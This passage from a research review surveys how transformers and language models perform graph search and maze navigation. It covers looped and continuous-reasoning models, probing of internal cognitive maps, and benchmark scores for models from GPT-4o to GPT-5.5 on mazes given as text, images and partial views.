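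Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *MUX*, train the mixture more directly, by making each continuous state match a weighted mixture of the tokens in one section of written reasoning. For breadth-first search, that section can list the whole frontier. They tested the method on two problems that work like layered graphs. In the first, the model must find the smallest non-negative total that can be made by giving each number in a list a plus or minus sign. In the second, it must decide whether five cards, combined from left to right, can make 24.

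| Method | Smallest total (%) | Make 24 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 68.4 | 74.4 |
| Written steps | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| Chain of continuous thought | 92.8 | 78.6 |
| CoT2, an earlier continuous method | 98.9 | 85.0 |
| MUX | 99.6 | 88.7 |

The original continuous method did worse than written steps on the card problem, so even though a vector can hold many branches, a trained model may not use that capacity. Suleymanzade and colleagues also cite recent evidence that continuous models often learn shortcuts when training supervises only the final answer or the end of the reasoning. Their theory shows that suitable states exist and that each determines the next, but unlike the earlier construction, it does not show that a particular transformer can compute them.

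### More loops than in training

The depth of a looped transformer can change after training. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied trees, tested whether extra loops let a trained model solve harder connectivity problems and found that they do, but only up to a point.

Their model starts with a matrix P that spreads information from each vertex to its neighbours. Each loop cubes this matrix, so the distance covered triples. After t loops, the state is

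H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − E)

where every entry of E is the same. If γ is 1, the model computes the matrix power exactly. If γ is below 1, each loop also moves the state towards E, which connects every vertex to every other.

Training usually leaves γ slightly below 1. When the model trains with too few loops to spread information evenly through each connected part, adding a little of E reduces the remaining error. The added E does no harm at the trained depth but builds up when the model runs for more loops. The model misses real connections if it runs too few loops and creates false ones if it runs too many. One model trained with three loops on four-vertex chains solved 16-vertex chains perfectly with six loops but failed with fewer or more.

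For the model to report a connection, the signal must cover the distance and pass a threshold. In the undirected two-arm graph, two loops are enough to carry information between the farthest vertices, but Yang and colleagues' formula requires five to guarantee a correct answer. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, and some depths outside the guaranteed range also succeeded in their experiments.

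Training with more loops widens the useful range but can make learning harder. From one set of starting weights and with the same amount of compute, models with up to four loops reached the best solution, while models with six or eight stayed near their initial error. Starting with γ closer to 1 largely solved this. The theory covers a simplified model with linear attention, no feed-forward network and the whole graph given as a matrix, so these numbers may not apply to ordinary looped transformers.

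*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) found a similar limit in more conventional models. The task was to start at one entity in a memorised graph and follow a given list of relations, at most 11 in training, so there were no branches to choose between. One model kept the current entity at a fixed position and read the next relation on each loop. The other moved along the list, computing each entity at the position of the corresponding relation. Both continued past 11 relations, and swapping internal states between examples changed the later entities as expected if the models work this way.

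Results from the second model directly support the earlier warning about probes, because the model could hold an entity in a form that was easy to decode but almost useless to the next loop. A probe-like readout identified an old copy of an entity 96.9% of the time, but the model's score for the next step was only 0.038, compared with 0.650 for a fresh copy. Adding one fixed direction to the old vector raised the score to 0.698.

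The states deteriorate on very long lists. In the first model, accuracy on relations 12 to 19 was 5.5% when the prompt contained 30 tokens. It rose to 83.6% when Liang and colleagues replaced the state with one from a shorter prompt that began the same way. The model still had the rule for following a relation but was applying it to a damaged state. Running more loops does not reliably repair the damage.

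### A recurrent model on 30 × 30 mazes

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that a 27-million-parameter recurrent model learned to find optimal paths in 30 × 30 mazes from 1,000 examples, without written reasoning or pretraining. The language models it was compared with used written reasoning and scored 0%. The comparison does not show that repeated layers are better than written steps in general, because the recurrent model was trained specifically on such mazes. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the design has two interacting transformer modules, called low-level and high-level, each of which carries a state from one update to the next.

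*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that later rounds of updates matter much on mazes, as they would if the model were carrying out a long search. The paper divides the model's run into segments and finds that, in successful cases, the solution nearly always appeared in a very early one. In some other cases, the updates moved towards a stable but wrong answer.

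In the same analysis, using mazes with the start and goal swapped raised accuracy, as did combining ten copies of the model saved during training. Swapping only reverses the correct path, so a reliable search should do equally well on both versions. The errors therefore depend partly on incidental features of the input and the training run. A segment contains several updates, so the model may still search within the first segment. But these results do not support the idea that it works through a hard maze by steadily extending a search over its whole run.

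### Which limits remain

The three routes all remove the fixed limit on the number of successive look-ups, but at different rates.

| Route | Rounds needed in the constructions | Limit that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Written depth-first search | Up to 2(n − 1) moves | One vertex per move, so avoiding a detour still requires look-ahead within a pass |
| Continuous states | About D | The vector needs room for the whole set of vertices |
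| Looped connectivity | Proportional to log D on chains | The state becomes unreliable after too many loops |

These methods also differ in how much they help training. A written record supplies a correct answer for every look-up, giving the partial credit that is missing from star graphs. The continuous models got similar help because their training moved through the written path one step at a time. The looped models of Yang and colleagues and of Liang and colleagues learned only from the final answer. They had enough depth for the task, but intermediate steps earned no credit until training found a repeated operation that worked.

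## Pretrained language models given graphs and mazes in text

Pretrained language models have learned from ordinary text and receive the graph or maze in their prompt, whereas most of the models in earlier sections trained only on graphs, mazes or walks. In 2023, pretrained models often failed on layouts of a few rooms. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer now solve most mazes of moderate size, but their scores still vary widely between studies.

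### Rooms described in words

In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that a rat in a maze learns something like a map of it, not just a series of turns. With such a map, which psychologists call a cognitive map, the animal can plan a new route when something blocks the usual one.

In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) tested whether eight language models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, could find routes through layouts described in words, such as which rooms open onto which. They varied the shape of the graph, the story around it, the question and the randomness of the model's sampling, and they repeated the prompts to avoid mistaking a lucky answer for ability.

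The models handled some of the simpler layouts, but on others they went through doors that did not exist, took needless detours or walked in loops. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the results do not support the idea that planning had emerged in these models without special training. They suggested that the models may not understand the layout or be able to work out a route from it.

Correct answers on a small layout are weak evidence that a model has an internal map of it. Suppose a prompt turns the two-arm graph from earlier into nine rooms and describes each arm in order, starting with the door from room 1 to room 2. A model can find the way to room 5 by copying room numbers from the text. If the goal is two doors away, the model only has to find two sentences that mention the same room. A model with a map should still succeed when the sentences come in a different order, the goal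 changes or someone locks a door.

### Links between names

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, looked for such a layout inside 11 open models. They gave each model two linked facts, for example that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, and asked about relationships the prompt did not state. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually answer, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

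The researchers then used a form of activation patching. They ran a second prompt about Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona, and copied the activations at "Eve" over those at the first "Beth". If those activations recorded that Eve's mother is Daisy, the model should have continued to say so. Instead, it answered as if Eve had taken Beth's place in the first family, as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. The activations seem to combine a name with a place in the structure, roughly as a sum:

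a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_place(s)

Further tests indicated that the models mainly store separate links between pairs of people and join them when a question requires it. They do not seem to place everyone in one coordinate system. The stored links are closer to the list of connections that Spies and colleagues found in their maze models than to the coordinates in Baumgartner and colleagues' foraging model.

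These results make it less likely that language models fail to find routes because they cannot represent a layout at all. But three people and two links are far simpler than a maze. If a model joins links only when asked, it must make many joins to find a long route, and it can do only a limited number of search steps without writing them down.

### The same maze in different formats

A model that forms a map of a maze should be able to solve the maze in whatever format the prompt presents it. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two text formats: a list of connected cells and a grid drawn with characters for walls and open spaces. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 86% of 5 × 5 mazes from the list but 34% from the drawing. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat also did much better with lists. GPT-5-mini did about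 equally badly with both, at 30% and 32%.

The advantage of lists depended on written reasoning. When Gemini was not asked to reason step by step, it solved 8% of the mazes from the list but still solved 34% from the drawing.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models use methods tied to one format instead of a general map. The scoring makes this less certain, because an answer had to match one stored route exactly, even though the mazes can contain loops and so may have several valid routes. This rule applied to both formats, so it cannot by itself explain the gap between them. However, with step-by-step prompts, all four models scored between 26% and 34% on drawn 5 × 5 mazes and between 10% and 14% on 9 × 9 ones. The similar scores suggest that something about the drawings or the scoring limited all the models, perhaps uncertainty about which coordinates to write.

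Other models can read grids drawn with text characters well. In *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 of 100 mazes given in this form, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90. When the same mazes were given as images, Sonnet solved at most 6 and Opus at most 31. The models' written reasoning showed that they misread the images. For one 8 × 8 maze, Sonnet and an earlier Opus model both described a 10 × 10 grid, then searched for a path through that incorrect grid.

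Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, also found that lists work best. Three older chat models solved an average of 34% of mazes of up to 7 × 7 from a list of open cells, 27% from descriptions in sentences, 15% from drawn grids and 7% from images. One likely reason is that a list states each cell's coordinates, while in a drawn grid a cell and the one below it are a whole row of characters apart.

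Li and colleagues also asked the models to compare distances within a maze. One prompt contained four questions, the last of which repeated the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini worked out the answer again in full, while Claude referred to its earlier analysis and DeepSeek gave a much shorter answer. Repeating the work is inefficient, but it does not show that a model lacks an internal map of the maze.

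A second test used the four corners and the centre. The first question compared the distances from corner A to the centre and to corner B, and the second compared the distances from corner D to the centre and to corner C. The third compared the distances from B to C and to the centre. Most models started from scratch on each question, which Li and colleagues treat as a failure to reuse knowledge. But neither distance in the third question appears in the first two, so the models had little to reuse.

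### Single decisions and whole routes

Jiang and colleagues separately tested the skills needed to find a route, using 1,050 loop-free mazes from 3 × 3 to 30 × 30. The models either wrote a whole route or answered one multiple-choice question about the same maze. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 10 × 10 mazes. Guessing would get 25% of the multiple-choice questions right.

| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.3-70B |
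|---|---|---|---|
| Write the whole route | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Say which neighbouring cells are open | 34 | 36 | 38 |
| Say which direction to head | 76 | 48 | 34 |
| Choose the branch that leads to the goal | 62 | 33 | 50 |

The researchers conclude that the models have the separate skills but cannot combine them over a long route. Some of these scores seem too low to count as skills, since a model that is wrong about which neighbouring cells are open almost two-thirds of the time does not have a usable map. The models did read the prompt correctly, since they could list the open cells in a given row at least 92% of the time at every maze size.

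Accumulated mistakes can explain most of the collapse. On 10 × 10 mazes, the models chose the right branch 48% of the time on average, and a route had about 5.5 junctions. If the choices were independent, the models would complete about 2% of the mazes (0.48^5.5), which matches the observed average.

Jiang and colleagues argue that following a route adds further difficulty, because the models chose correctly less often at junctions along a route than when asked about a single junction. On 7 × 7 mazes, they were right 52% of the time at single junctions and 43% along routes. On 30 × 30 mazes, the figures were 40% and 12%. However, early mistakes could produce much of this difference, because the figure for routes counts every junction the model visits. After a wrong turn, a model must go back to reach the goal, and the models successfully backed out of dead ends at most 2% of the time. Every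 later junction on the wrong branch can then count as another mistake, and large mazes have more of these junctions.

In another experiment, a program walked along the corridors and returned from dead ends, while the model only chose which way to go at junctions. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 0% to 80% on 10 × 10 mazes and from 2% to 94% on 7 × 7 mazes. On the 7 × 7 mazes, it rose only to 8% when the program did not return from dead ends and the model was not told in the prompt that it was at a junction.

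The successful version needed an average of 49 decisions on 10 × 10 mazes, compared with 5.5 junctions on the direct route. With a program that returns from every dead end and a record of failed branches, even random choices would eventually solve a loop-free maze. The improvement therefore shows how much backtracking matters, but is much weaker evidence of GPT-4o's ability to choose a direction.

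### Training a model to write out the map

A language model trained on small mazes does not necessarily learn a method that works on larger ones. Li and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an older Google language model, on 5 × 5 mazes. It solved 81% of new 5 × 5 mazes but only 9% of 9 × 9 mazes.

In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained models to write out a "cognitive map" before giving a route. The model lists the possible moves from each cell and where they lead until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back. It can also build the map from the goal towards the start. The training set contained 50,000 grids of up to 10 × 10 cells, each with one valid route, and the test grids went up to 20 × 20.

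| What the model writes before its route | Correct routes (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.0 |
| The correct route, traced back from the goal | 26.5 |
| A map built from the start | 61.8 |
| A map built from the goal | 76.5 |

The written map is a record of a search, unlike the internal maps that other researchers found with probes and patching. Like the written searches in the previous section, it helps because the model can write down the branches before choosing between them.

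The method still solved a smaller share of mazes as they became harder. Kim and colleagues measured complexity separately from grid size, and the most complex training maze had a score of 15. At a score of 25, the models with maps solved more than 40% of mazes, while the others solved almost none.

GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B and OpenAI's o1 did not use the method successfully after seeing up to four examples of written maps, but o1 solved up to 38% of mazes when the examples contained only routes. OpenAI had trained o1, an early reasoning model, to work through problems in writing before answering, so it may already have had its own search method.

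### Reasoning models on deeper graphs

Reasoning models seemed to have solved graph search by early 2025. On the hard part of NLGraph, an older benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96%, compared with 75% for GPT-4o and 79% for DeepSeek-V3. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, reported these scores and explained why they say little about search. The benchmark uses random graphs with N vertices and a probability p for each edge. The average distance between two vertices is about

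(ln N − γ) / ln(pN) + 1/2

where γ is about 0.577. The graphs have at least 26 vertices and an edge probability of at least 0.3, which gives an average distance of no more than about 1.8. Their lookahead cannot be larger than that on average.

The team, which included Saparov, therefore adapted the generator for balanced graphs to produce much deeper ones. They varied the lookahead from 2 to 800 and used 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the start, with ten graphs for each combination. They tested the January 2025 version of o3-mini, the May 2025 version of R1, GPT-4o and V3. Each model had to write the full path.

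Every model's accuracy fell abruptly to zero as the lookahead increased. The reasoning models could handle longer lookaheads than the ordinary ones, up to about 100 to 200, and all the models failed at shorter lookaheads when the graphs had more branches. The team tested the full o3 model from April 2025 only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it found 10% of the paths in graphs with two branches and none in graphs with more.

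Adding branches also makes the graph larger. At a lookahead of 100, a graph with two branches has at least about 200 vertices, and one with 16 branches has at least about 1,600. The experiment therefore cannot separate the difficulty of choosing among more branches from the difficulty of reading a longer list.

Graphs consisting of a single chain of up to 1,536 edges removed the choice between branches. Accuracy was higher than with two branches but still dropped quickly on long chains. When the prompt listed the edges in path order, however, all the models were nearly perfect. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding the next edge in a long shuffled list.

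A model that picked the wrong edge 1% of the time would complete only 37% of 100-edge chains, and the error rate probably rises as the list grows.

R1's written reasoning contains this kind of error. The team read 20 cases at lookaheads of at least 300 in which R1 wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 cases it had missed an edge partway along, and in 5 it had missed an edge leaving the start. The steps after the mistake were usually consistent with one another, but they searched the wrong part of the graph. The small models of Saparov and colleagues also had trouble with single look-ups in large graphs.

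Token limits did not cause the drop, since both reasoning models rarely reached them. The models wrote more tokens as lookahead increased to a medium level, then fewer beyond it. On the hardest graphs they stopped early, sometimes with an incomplete path or a claim that no path existed, although they usually had tokens left to check more branches.

The models did worse when the same graphs were written as lists of facts in ordinary sentences and they had to name only the next step of a proof. Accuracy began to collapse at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. It often levelled off near 50% with two branches and 25% with four, as it would if the models were guessing.

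Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do not generalise beyond the complexity that is common in their training data. The results show a clear limit for models from early 2025, but the failures could come from unreliable look-ups as much as from an inability to search. The limit was also high enough that the models would be able to handle most questions about two of the paper's collections of real-world graphs, where a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile. With written reasoning, these models also got far beyond the seven steps that the newer GPT-5.4 managed without it.

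### Searching an image in writing

Rodríguez Salgado's main test, run in March and April 2026, presents each maze as an image. A model must report whether the goal is reachable and, if so, give a shortest route and its length. The core set has 100 mazes of up to 13 × 13, and a separate set has ten mazes of 20 × 20. The table shows how many core mazes models solved at different levels of reasoning.

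| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 tokens per solved maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 15 | 668 |
| Low | 85 | 92 | 1,096 |
| Medium | 91 | 96 | 2,172 |

Eight of the 15 mazes that GPT-5.5 solved without reasoning were nearly empty grids with a straight route. Both models solved all eight, so they could evidently read the images, but they lacked a way to find a route around walls without writing out their reasoning.

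Rodríguez Salgado argues that the models copy the image into a text grid and then search it one step at a time. The clearest examples come from Claude's visible reasoning, in which it tries a route, runs into a wall, backs up and tries another. This is closer to depth-first search than to the breadth-first search in the paper's title. Sonnet 4.6 wrote out the rows of the grid even when the prompt told it not to. For GPT-5.5, the evidence is mainly that its score rises with the amount of reasoning, so its method is less certain.

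On the 20 × 20 mazes, GPT-5.5 at medium effort answered 4 of 10 correctly. Three of those four had no route, so it found a correct route in only one of the seven solvable mazes. Rodríguez Salgado blames the limit of 8,192 output tokens, but the model reached that limit in only two of its six failures. In another, it wrongly said that the goal was unreachable, and in the other three it gave the right length but a route that did not match the answer key.

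Some of those three routes may have been correct, because the answer key stores at most 50 shortest routes per maze. On an open grid, a trip of eight steps right and eight steps down has 12,870 shortest routes. The walls rule out most of these, but more than 50 may remain. The scores on the core set are consistent with this. GPT-5.5 solved all 16 mazes in the group with large grids and many obstacles, and all four of its failures were in groups that included more open grids.

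### Mazes that the model must explore

In Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, the model moves through a grid of 19 × 21 cells, choosing one step at a time. It sees only a 5 × 5 window around its position and another around the goal, and each step reveals more of the map. The prompt always includes the map revealed so far, so the model does not have to remember it. The model cannot use code or other tools.

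GPT-5 reached the goal every time in all three layouts. With five examples in the prompt, it took 26, 44 and 32 steps, while the shortest routes take 26, 25 and 24. Some detours are unavoidable when most of the map is hidden, so the extra steps may not mean poor planning. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI reasoning model, also succeeded every time.

The perfect scores cover only three fixed mazes, however, and results can depend heavily on the choice of maze. GPT-5-mini always reached the goal in the layout meant to be hardest but never in the medium one. Several ordinary chat models got stuck in loops, often in a corner, because they tended to move up or right. Loops were also among the failures in CogEval.

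In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, Potapov (2026) gives the model the size of the grid and its starting position, but no map. The model learns about walls from messages after each move. The mazes in the hardest group tested have 5 × 4 cells and include rivers and pits that move the player to another cell. In July 2026, Potapov reported that GPT-5.5 solved about 30% of these mazes and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 40%. When the models wrote notes before each move, they solved 60% and 70%, respectively.

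Potapov takes this increase as evidence that the models do not build the map internally. But writing notes also gives a model more computation before each move, so it might already have been tracking its position and used the extra writing to plan. He made only a few runs with these two models, so the exact gains are also uncertain.

*GraphWalk* (Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman, 2026) gave GPT-4.1 ten 10 × 10 mazes as text, and the model solved one. It solved all ten when given two tools, one that lists a cell's open neighbours and one that returns the connected path through the cells visited so far. The model also received each cell's straight-line distance to the goal. The tools do not choose a route, but they prevent the model from inventing connections and keep a record of where it has been. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini solved all ten mazes without tools.

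### Why the scores conflict

The highest and lowest scores come from tasks that make very different demands on the model.

| Study | Model | Information and help | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o | List of open cells, 10 × 10 | 0% |
| Ghandi and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Whole maze as text, 10 × 10 | 10% |
| Ghandi and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | The same mazes with tools | 100% |
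| Ghandi and colleagues | o3-mini | The same mazes without tools | 100% |
| Rameshkumar and colleagues | o3 | Shuffled edges, lookahead of 300 or more | 0–10% |
| Rodríguez Salgado | GPT-5.5 | Image, no reasoning | 15% |
| Rodríguez Salgado | GPT-5.5 | Image, medium reasoning | 96% |
| Rodríguez Salgado | GPT-5.5 | Image, 20 × 20, medium reasoning | 40% |
| Sandfuchs and colleagues | GPT-5 | Map updated after each step | 100% |
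| Potapov | GPT-5.5 | Messages only, then with notes | About 30%, then 60% |

Written reasoning improves results the most. It raised GPT-5.5 from 15% to 96% on the same images, and it accounts for the gap between o3-mini and GPT-4.1 on the same text mazes. Input format matters most when a model misreads the maze, as Claude did with images. Tools and updated maps keep track of the search for the model, which is why GPT-5 can cross a large grid that it sees piece by piece, while GPT-5.5 often fails in a hidden maze of 20 cells.

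The scoring rules also differ. Ghandi and colleagues accept any valid route, and Sandfuchs and colleagues only require the model to reach the goal. Rodríguez Salgado requires a shortest route from the answer key. To be sure a route is the shortest, a model has to rule out all shorter ones, which can take much more searching than finding one that works.

The most recent of these scores, from April and July 2026, are for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which is much better than GPT-5.5 at following a chain of look-ups without writing out the steps, so the failures in the table don't necessarily reflect the limits of current models.
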